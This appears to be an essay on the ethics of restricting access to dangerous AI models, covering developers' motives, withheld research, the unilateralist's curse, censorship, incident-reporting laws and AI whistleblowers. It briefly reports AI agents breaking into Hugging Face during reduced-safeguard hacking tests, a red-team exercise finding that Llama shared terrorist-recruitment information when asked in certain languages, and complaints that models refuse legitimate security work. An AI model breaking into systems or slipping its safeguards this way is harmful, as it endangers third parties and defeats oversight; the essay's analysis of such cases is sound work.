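OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The testers included the US government and companies that protect important infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

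The public and restricted versions of a model can differ greatly in what they will do. In August OpenAI measured how often its previous models would carry out advanced cybersecurity tasks. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and a version for approved experts completed 95%, according to SiliconANGLE. Many security professionals were already complaining that the leading models refused legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra would sometimes do the same.

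### Judging one's own case

Anthropic and OpenAI both have financial reasons to restrict these models. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and in September both companies were preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as "the best of both worlds" because it lets the companies keep hacking tools from criminals while charging others for them. The UN committee that monitors the right to science warns of a similar conflict of interest when companies fund research related to their own business.

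OpenAI faced a similar suspicion in 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, fearing people would use them to write fake news or impersonate others by email. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that one critic, Lipton, suggested this was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI published the model in four sizes, starting with the smallest. Its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for releasing the largest. The company may have enjoyed the publicity, but it cannot have been withholding GPT-2 to sell it, since it gave the model away within a year.

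The motives for restricting Mythos are harder to judge. Richard Waters, a *Financial Times* journalist, thinks outsiders cannot tell how much is self-interest and how much is caution. In *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, he also reports another explanation from the security expert Bruce Schneier, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would have wanted the model. If so, restricting it cost the company little.

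Commey, whose model of delay compares how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes for a withheld model, also gives a formula for what a purely self-interested developer would choose:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the developer's profit under a given release policy, and J is the total harm that results, with later harm counting for less. The developer bears a share χ of that harm itself, for example through lawsuits. It picks the policy that makes U largest.

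Withholding a model can be profitable and still harm the public. Suppose a hypothetical developer bears 10% of any harm and earns more by restricting its model, because approved customers have no other supplier. In this example, restriction also leads to more harm, because many defenders go without the tool while skilled attackers find substitutes.

| Policy | Profit | Total harm | Harm the developer bears | What the developer gains |
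|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | $100 million | $90 million | $9 million | $91 million |
| Release with safeguards | $80 million | $50 million | $5 million | $75 million |

Restricting the model leaves the developer $16 million better off but increases total harm by $40 million. The developer would prefer release only if it had to bear more than half the harm, since its share of the extra $40 million would then exceed the $20 million in profit it would lose by releasing. In other cases, even making the developer pay for all the harm might not be enough to make it prefer release, because the formula leaves out benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as researchers who would have built on the model.

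Profit can also lead a developer to release too much. Commey points out that giving a model away may undercut a rival's product or make the developer's technology the industry standard, while strangers suffer from the misuse. If the figures in the two rows were swapped, the developer would release a model that it ought to restrict. Customers can push in the same direction. In September Anthropic adjusted its filters to intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, after customers had complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. This may have been a sensible correction, because Anthropic had admitted in June that the filters were stricter than they should be, but a company with impatient customers also has a commercial reason to conclude that its filters are too strict.

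Nobody has measured these quantities for Mythos or Astra, so the formula cannot be used to determine whether either restriction harms the public. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for the public Fable 5, which is some evidence against simple profiteering because customers did not pay extra for the restricted abilities. Anthropic may still have profited from the restriction if companies that wanted Mythos also bought other services.

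### Taking research and not returning it

An AI developer, like any scientist who draws on other people's results, has a duty of gratitude for the published research it uses. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A company that uses such work and gives nothing back fails in that duty.

Google has since become less willing to share its research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report based on interviews with seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They said DeepMind had made it harder to publish in order to protect its competitive edge. It now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.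 Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

These scientists described a commercial policy and did not mention danger. Their account suggests that developers withhold research for commercial advantage even when they have no safety reason. When a developer does give a safety reason, the public cannot assume that it is the only one.

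Google could reply that it gave away the transformer and a rival used it to take the lead. That is a fair answer to OpenAI, since gratitude does not require anyone to keep giving to people who give nothing back, but a poor one to university researchers, whose papers DeepMind can still read on the day they appear. The policy may also have hurt Google. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind got worse at attracting and keeping researchers around the time it tightened the rules, and that the data firm Zeki thinks the rules may have been part of the reason.

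Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious charge, that DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If any of those weaknesses put users at risk, DeepMind had a duty to warn someone who could fix them, and commercial advantage doesn't override that duty.

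AI companies have generally become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 on how much they tell the public. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Index changed its criteria in 2025, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all scored in the middle, perhaps because they want to avoid looking secretive but gain little from being the most open.

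Danger is unlikely to explain most of this secrecy. The Index found that scores depended heavily on how much effort companies put into reporting, and that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more. A developer that cannot safely publish a method can still give something back, for example by publishing its safety tests or what it has learned about misuse.

### Using what others may not

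Anthropic's own scientists used Mythos 5 for biology before outsiders could. It helped them speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, it produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 target proteins, and the company said it was investigating those candidates. Meanwhile, the public version passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and outside biologists had to wait for a programme that would at first admit only a few.

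Whether this was fair depends on what rule Anthropic was following. Anthropic was using the model for biology itself, so it could not consistently hold that nobody should use such a model that way. A rule allowing only people who can keep the model secure and have no harmful purpose would be consistent, but Anthropic would then have to admit a university or a rival drug company that met the same standard. The exclusion was temporary, since life scientists could apply for access by November, but a few months' head start in drug research can be worth a great deal of money.

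Some of the filters are harder to justify by a rule Anthropic would accept for itself. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they flag requests about building cutting-edge AI, which is Anthropic's own business. They also flag distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic argues that distilled copies could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if the company offered to relax this restriction for competitors with equally strong safeguards.

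A developer's own use of its AI can also be dangerous. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Restrictions on customers alone would not have prevented this.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, delayed its larger training runs until late August and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. These steps delayed a product it wanted to sell, so they are better evidence of concern than its statements about the danger.

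### Who gets protected

If Anthropic gives defensive tools to a hospital in Ohio but not to one in Leipzig, it needs a reason that the patients in Leipzig could accept, because they have done nothing to deserve a less secure hospital.

Developers have a fairly good defence for restricting access, because unequal access does not always mean unequal protection. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, anyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners the company added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Giving the model to those organisations first may protect more people, including people outside the United States, than giving it to individual hospitals would.

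This reason applies only to software that many people share. A German bank that writes its own programs gains nothing from repairs to an American bank's programs, so it needs either the model or someone to run the model for it. Nagel's complaint is therefore strongest for institutions with their own software.

Waters was also worried about competition, and suggests that software companies will lose business if they cannot assure customers that Mythos has checked their products. The makers of a rejected product have a weaker claim than people whose safety is at stake. But approved companies gain an advantage from the restriction, which gives them a reason to want it to continue, and they are also best placed to tell the public whether it is still necessary.

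Both developers have tried to help defenders who cannot pay. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered American states and water utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These offers reduce the unfairness, but a small hospital also needs someone who knows how to use the credits.

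### The developers' replies

Developers can reply that the danger is real. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed Mythos's abilities mattered, although some doubted the most alarming claims. Programmers have since patched flaws that the model found in OpenBSD and Linux. This evidence shows that Anthropic did not invent the danger, but it does not explain why one bank got access before another.

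Developers can also argue that rivals may soon release something similar. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also argues that defenders have little time to prepare. This is a good reason to give some defenders a head start instead of waiting until everyone can have the model safely. It is also a reason to give other defenders access quickly, and it counts against keeping any restriction much longer than rivals take to release similar models.

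Developers can also reply that their revenue pays for safety work, such as vetting customers, monitoring their use and testing safeguards, which a bankrupt developer could not do. This justifies charging banks that can afford to pay, but not turning away a water company that cannot. A developer that makes this argument should say how much of the revenue it spends on safety. Free credits are only partly a gift, because they also introduce future customers to the product.

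The best reply is that a mixed motive does not make a restriction wrong. Ross distinguished doing the right thing from doing it for a good reason. On his view, someone who repays a debt only because he fears being sued has still done what he ought to do. Similarly, if restricting Mythos protects people, Anthropic ought to restrict it even if its main motive is profit.

Motives still matter as evidence. A lender can check whether the debtor has paid, but the public cannot check what an unreleased model can do and has to rely largely on the developer's word. That word is weaker evidence when the developer profits from being believed.

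### Signs that a restriction is protective

Whittlestone and Ovadya want the field to set up processes that stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Until such processes exist, outsiders can look for behaviour that would be expensive for a developer interested only in profit:

- own use: the developer limits its own use of the capability, or at least puts its staff under the same checks as outsiders;
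- outside checks: people who do not depend on the developer for money or access confirm the danger;
- need: access goes to those who can protect the most people, whether or not they can pay;
- an end: the developer sets a date or a condition for lifting the restriction;
- shared safety findings: it tells rivals what it learns about dangers and safeguards.

No single sign is decisive. For example, a developer might have a good reason to keep a capability for its own safety tests, or be unable to name a date. But a restriction with none of these signs would look like a way to protect sales.

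The restriction on Mythos does fairly well, and its weakest point is Anthropic's own use of the model. The company used it for potentially profitable drug research while keeping outside biologists waiting, and did not explain in its June announcement what checks applied to its own scientists. The danger from those scientists was probably small, since they already worked for the company that held the model. But Anthropic could have given a few university laboratories access at the same time, under the same supervision.

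Outsiders have confirmed much of the danger. Within two months, Anthropic's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. However, Waters notes that Anthropic did not fully disclose the tests behind its original warning, and the partners depend on the company for continued access to the model.

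*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Testers would then not have to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

Access has followed need more closely over time. The first named partners were large American organisations, most of them technology companies, and others spent two months lobbying to join. The June group was more international, and Anthropic chose it mainly by how many people an attack could affect. Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check how well it applied this standard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also recommends basing access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, but with independent bodies setting the conditions.

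Ability to pay still affects who benefits. In August Anthropic let business customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own software for flaws. This is safer than giving them the unrestricted model, and Anthropic could offer the same scans free to hospitals and water companies that cannot afford the plan. Even if it was right to exclude them at first, Anthropic owes them something for the months they went without access.

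Anthropic has shared some of its safety findings with competitors. Google, which makes rival models, was one of the first partners, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also reported software flaws to the maintainers, whoever they worked for. It would help if Anthropic also gave rivals the tests it uses to find ways around its filters, since a criminal refused by one company's model will try another's.

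In April Anthropic said it hoped to release models like Mythos widely once it had strong enough safeguards, and two months later it released Fable 5. By November approved users of the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, paid $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two-thirds less than the original prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But only vetted organisations can use the model's full hacking abilities, and the company has not said when that will change.

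Anthropic's forecast that rivals would need six to 12 months from June 2026 to match the first Mythos model suggests reviewing the decision between December 2026 and June 2027. If models that capable become freely available, skilled attackers will have them, and Anthropic should stop restricting abilities at that level even if it still restricts newer ones. If it kept charging approved customers for something any criminal could download, its critics would be right to conclude that the restriction was protecting its business.

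## Who should decide, and when may an employee speak out?

The decision whether to publish a dangerous finding could belong to the discoverer, her employer, the journal that receives her paper, a board of experts or the government. An AI developer that restricts its own model has a stake in that decision, but letting someone else decide does not guarantee a better outcome.

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
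|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Understands the finding best, and stops nobody else from publishing | Gains credit by publishing, and may know little about security |
| Employer | Can control who sees the finding and pay for safeguards | May profit from secrecy or from release |
| Journal | Can consult outside experts before the paper spreads | Sees the work only once it is finished, and the author can post it elsewhere |
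| Expert board | Can bring scientists and security specialists together | Depends on whoever appoints it, and often can only advise |
| Government | Has secret intelligence and can compel people to obey | Can use secrecy to hide its own failures |

American biology has mostly relied on the first three. In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, accepted that there was a case for censoring some research but recommended voluntary restraint instead, because censorship would slow useful work. The biosecurity board that later advised on the H5N1 papers had no power to stop them. It was also not independent enough to be a good check on the National Institutes of Health. Evans and colleagues point out that the institutes both coordinated the board and paid for research of the kind it assessed. In 2014, as worries about the safety of such research grew, the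 institutes dismissed the board's founding members.

### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each discoverer is risky even if all of them are careful and public-spirited. Suppose five laboratories separately find the same way to make a virus more contagious. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With twenty laboratories it would be 88%. In general, if each of N laboratories has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that the method gets out is:

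1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In the same way, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone.

The 41% figure holds only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all knew equally little about terrorism, they might all be wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 10%. But in that case they would gain nothing by consulting one another and would need outside advice.

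The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. Suppose five organisations must all approve a warning about a flaw in hospital pumps. The warning would save lives, but each organisation has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would only cause panic. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore a cautious rule for publishing a dangerous method, but it is reckless for warnings because one mistaken refusal can block a warning that would save lives.

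Their remedy is a principle of conformity. People who act for the common good, and who could each publish or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way is to hold a vote and respect the result. If the five laboratories did this, the method would come out only if at least three of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

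Consulting other laboratories about a dangerous finding can spread it. A laboratory that cannot safely ask can still suppose that every other laboratory with the same result has decided against publishing, and consider whether it would still be confident that publishing is right. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how much more cautious a laboratory should be when others could also publish. A laboratory deciding alone should publish whenever the benefits seem to exceed the harms. If two laboratories could each publish, each should do so only if the apparent net benefit is at least about half the typical error in their estimates (0.54 standard deviations). With four, it should be at least as large as the typical error. Nobody can measure the benefits of a real paper so precisely, but if nobody else has published a result, others may have found it and seen a good reason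 not to.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among laboratories that can make the virus leaves out laboratories that never learned how because they thought it too dangerous, as well as the millions of people a pandemic could kill. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't resolve them. Since scientists gain credit by publishing, the vote should at least include some people who would gain no credit from publication.

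The most serious objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to it would presumably have voted against leaking it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such acts may have done more good than harm. They suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, or that people in the past were so deferential to authority that the curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession.

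But Ellsberg was exposing what officials had kept from the public, not teaching anyone how to make a weapon. Nobody can recall a dangerous method once it is published, so several people should have to agree before anyone publishes one. One person should be enough to start a warning, because people can correct a mistaken warning, though it may do some harm first. Preferably, that person should take the warning to someone who can check it quickly.

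### When a government may censor

A government could prevent the curse by forbidding everyone to publish, and Evans and colleagues think that in extreme cases it should. They argue that if a method were as dangerous as the one for Miller and Selgelid's imaginary microbe, only someone who valued scientific freedom absolutely would leave the decision to publish to scientists and a journal.

But they do not want officials to censor a paper whenever its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Repressive governments routinely justify censorship by calling speech dangerous, and democratic ones are sometimes tempted to. In 2003 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change. Even honest officials have lopsided incentives. If they allow a paper and a terrorist uses it, people will blame them, but if they suppress a paper that would have led to a vaccine,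 probably nobody will find out. Uncertainty about what officials will decide can also have the chilling effect that worries Resnik. Telling officials to give extra weight to scientific freedom would not remove that uncertainty, because scientists would still have to guess how much extra weight officials would give.

Evans and colleagues borrow three safeguards from the theory of free speech. The first is the separation of powers. Judges who are independent of the legislature can strike down its laws. Similarly, the people who review dangerous research should be independent of the agency that funds it and of politicians facing an election.

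The second is strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply when the government restricts speech because of its content. The restriction must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it and limit speech no more than necessary. Courts are more lenient about rules that govern only the time, place or manner of speech. Evans and colleagues would likewise require stronger reasons for more intrusive measures, so suppressing a result would be harder to justify than withdrawing funding. They consider the delay in publishing the botulinum toxin's sequence closer to a rule about time, because the researchers meant it to be temporary.

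The third safeguard, which comes from an early theory that Scanlon later revised, limits the reasons a government may give for suppressing information. Scanlon thought a government may ban instructions for making bombs at home, because citizens can accept the ban and still regard themselves as free people who make up their own minds. He thought it may not ban revolutionary pamphlets, even if they would lead to just as much violence, because it would then be deciding which arguments citizens may hear. On this view, a government may suppress a recipe for a pandemic virus but not climate data that embarrasses it.

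Scanlon's test works only against officials who give their real reasons. An official who wants to hide a laboratory accident can claim to be preventing a pandemic. Someone independent therefore has to read the suppressed finding and decide whether the danger is real, which makes the separation of powers the most important of the three.

Censorship may also fail, since scientists can post their work online and rivals abroad can publish first. Evans and colleagues answer that even imperfect secrecy is worthwhile if the alternative might be billions of deaths. They suggest confining the riskiest experiments to a few secure laboratories, or even one, and rewarding the scientists there in ways other than publication. Confinement could work for viruses that are dangerous to handle, but not for a mathematical attack that someone can find with a rented computer. They admit that rules attached to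 public funding do not cover private research, which includes most work on advanced AI.

### Information that is born secret

The United States already has a very strong form of censorship for nuclear weapons. Most official information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a student working from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

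The best-known test of this rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. Zhang and Henderson explain on a Princeton technology policy blog that the government sued to stop it, conceding that the facts were public but arguing that nobody had revealed certain concepts together before. The judge hesitated, then ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article.

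Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of the unilateralist's curse. Several governments knew how the bomb worked and each kept it secret, but one magazine was enough to make the design public. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that exposing this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. They were right that citizens need to debate nuclear policy, but citizens can do so without knowing how to design a bomb. However, if a journalist without secret documents could work out the design, a foreign government's physicists probably could too, so the injunction may not have protected many people.

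The "born secret" rule at least covers a narrow subject with few peaceful uses, but it makes ideas illegal to share without requiring anyone to consider whether they are dangerous. A similar rule for biology would be much worse, because so many findings about viruses are dual use.

Zhang and Henderson think the rule may already apply to AI. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer might be illegally communicating secret data, even if the model had assembled the answer from public sources. An openly released model might itself be born secret if users could extract such information from it. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, filters could block the answer, so perhaps only the answer would be secret.

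Under their reading, a developer that has publicly warned about its models' nuclear abilities might have supplied evidence against itself, because the Act punishes people who have reason to believe that the information will be used to injure the United States. Developers should not have to fear prosecution for giving a warning. Zhang and Henderson want the government to say clearly when a model would break the law and how developers should test for it, which would remove some of this risk.

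### A study of AI flaws that nobody published

The US government has also reportedly withheld findings about AI for reasons unrelated to danger. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a programme at NIST, the US standards agency. They found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a *Wired* investigation. For example, Meta's Llama model would share information about joining terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

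The researchers wrote a report that never came out, as one of them confirms in a short note, *unofficial publication* (2025). A year after the exercise, its organisers still described the agency involved only as an "undisclosed" government partner (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025).

Several people told *Wired* that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant instead suspected that officials objected to the report's connection with diversity policies. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, so the evidence about motives comes from anonymous sources.

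Danger could have justified withholding the exact wording of the attacks until the companies had repaired their systems, but not hiding that safeguards failed in several languages or that parts of NIST's own guide to AI risks were criticized as too vague to use. The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they could start on repairs, but their customers learned nothing. If the motive was as reported, the decision also fails Scanlon's test, because avoiding a quarrel with a new president is not a reason citizens could be expected to accept.

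If each partner in a joint exercise can veto publication, one agency could block a report that dozens of people helped to produce. The organisers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand that any partner may publish a summary after, say, 90 days, with the dangerous details removed.

### What AI developers must report

Officials cannot decide what to do about a dangerous AI capability they don't know about. In June 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software flaws to AI capabilities. Anyone who discovered that a model could, for instance, break into power stations would tell a US government coordinator. Before the public heard about important reports, the coordinator would pass them to agencies and companies that could prepare defences.

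The power companies could then use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, but a model that helped people design viruses might leave health agencies with years of work. The researchers also warned that a vague definition of a dangerous capability would lead some companies to overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports for fear of penalties, and others to keep quiet for fear that the law would not protect their disclosures.

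The United States has adopted parts of this idea. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Gold Eagle clearing house plays a similar role to the proposed coordinator, but only for security flaws that AI has found. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would add testing before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

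Mandatory reporting has come from the states and from Europe:

- California: under SB 53, a 2025 law, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally.
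- New York: the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
- European Union: under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

These laws are better at revealing accidents than dangerous abilities. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and other harm that has already happened. If a company learns that its model could help someone make a virus, but nobody has yet used it to do so, the company may have no incident to report. The state would then learn about the ability only if the company included it in a risk summary or described it when releasing the model.

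The state laws may not last, either. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies that month to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. In exchange, it would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo outside audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. That could be a good trade for the public, but only if Congress passes the new requirements along with the override.

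### When an employer stays silent

Suppose Leila tests models for an AI company. She finds that its newest model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a dangerous virus. Her managers leave this result out of the company's safety report and keep selling the model.

If Leila tells an outsider, she will be a whistleblower, an insider who goes around the usual chain of command to reveal hidden wrongdoing and stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* says many philosophers think whistleblowing needs justification because employees owe their firms loyalty. Others reply that a job is just an exchange of work for money. Even if they are right, Leila has a reason to keep quiet, because she signed a confidentiality agreement and so has a duty of fidelity. But that duty is weak here, because the company is using the agreement to hide deadly faults from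 customers. That policy fails Kant's test because the company could not state it publicly.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out for engineers:

- serious harm: the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- telling a superior: the employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective;
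- internal routes: she has tried the organisation's other procedures, or as many as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable;
- evidence: she has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
- prospect of success: she has good reason to believe that speaking out will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George thought that the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible and that all five together make it obligatory.

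Leila can probably meet the first three. She should complain to her manager and then use any confidential channel the company has. Microsoft, for example, lets employees report concerns about its AI safety framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If the model were going on sale the next morning, she could skip some of these steps. The first condition is the hardest to apply, because she knows that the model could help a killer but doesn't know whether it will. De George's wording would excuse too many companies if it demanded certainty, so a serious and credible risk of mass death should be enough.

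Leila may not meet De George's last two conditions. Her evidence consists of test records that contain dangerous instructions, and outsiders could not repeat the tests without the company's model. Speaking out might also end her career and achieve nothing. After Tyler Shultz exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, he and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with its lawyers. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether such risks make whistleblowing admirable but not required. On De George's view, then, Leila may speak out but perhaps need not.

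The answer would change if she could go to a regulator with the power to inspect the model and the duty to protect her. The regulator could gather the missing evidence, and she would be more likely to succeed and would risk less. Good whistleblower laws therefore make speaking out safer and, by De George's reasoning, can also make it a duty where it was previously only permitted.

Michael Davis thinks De George's theory does not fit real whistleblowers, who often suffer badly, reveal wrongs other than physical harm, and fail to prevent anything. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the space shuttle Challenger after it exploded, too late to save the crew. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases.

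According to Davis, the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. Employees must speak out if they believe that their firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. This fits Leila well. Customers trust the safety report partly because the company employs people like her to run tests, so she would help mislead them by staying silent. She must speak even if she doubts it will do any good.

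Davis explains why Leila has a stronger duty than a payroll clerk who overhears the same news, but his theory gives the clerk almost no reason to speak. The clerk still has a duty of easy rescue if he can safely send an anonymous tip. The theory also applies only to current employees, so Leila could apparently escape her duty by resigning. That seems wrong, because customers would still be relying on a report she had helped to make credible, and she would owe them a correction as reparation. Finally, De George's focus on harm works better than Davis's theory if her managers had honestly misunderstood the test, because the company might not be doing anything seriously wrong, but the model would be just as dangerous.

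Neither theory requires her to publish the method. She can prevent the harm by telling someone who can restrict the model, and end her complicity by revealing that the safety report is incomplete.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the law since

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose shares worth nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its agreements. In June that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws did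 not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

The signatories wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. Employees would be free to publish confidential information about risks only if such channels did not exist or had failed. This request is reasonable, and it is close to De George's rule about trying internal routes first.

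American law still protects these employees unevenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that government employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most advanced AI. California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law covers only employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, so it would protect Leila but not the payroll clerk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

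It may be hard to prove that a danger is specific and substantial, since experts disagree about how likely AI disasters are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a similar phrase in federal law, cites a proposal to also protect employees who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard is better for reports to a regulator, who can dismiss mistaken ones. SB 53 moves partway towards this standard by requiring only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists.

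Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, provided they reasonably believe what they report. It would cover the clerk, and it would cover Leila even after she resigned.

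Even a good law cannot help an employee who cannot prove why she was dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk raising concerns. Anonymous reporting helps because the company does not know whom to punish.

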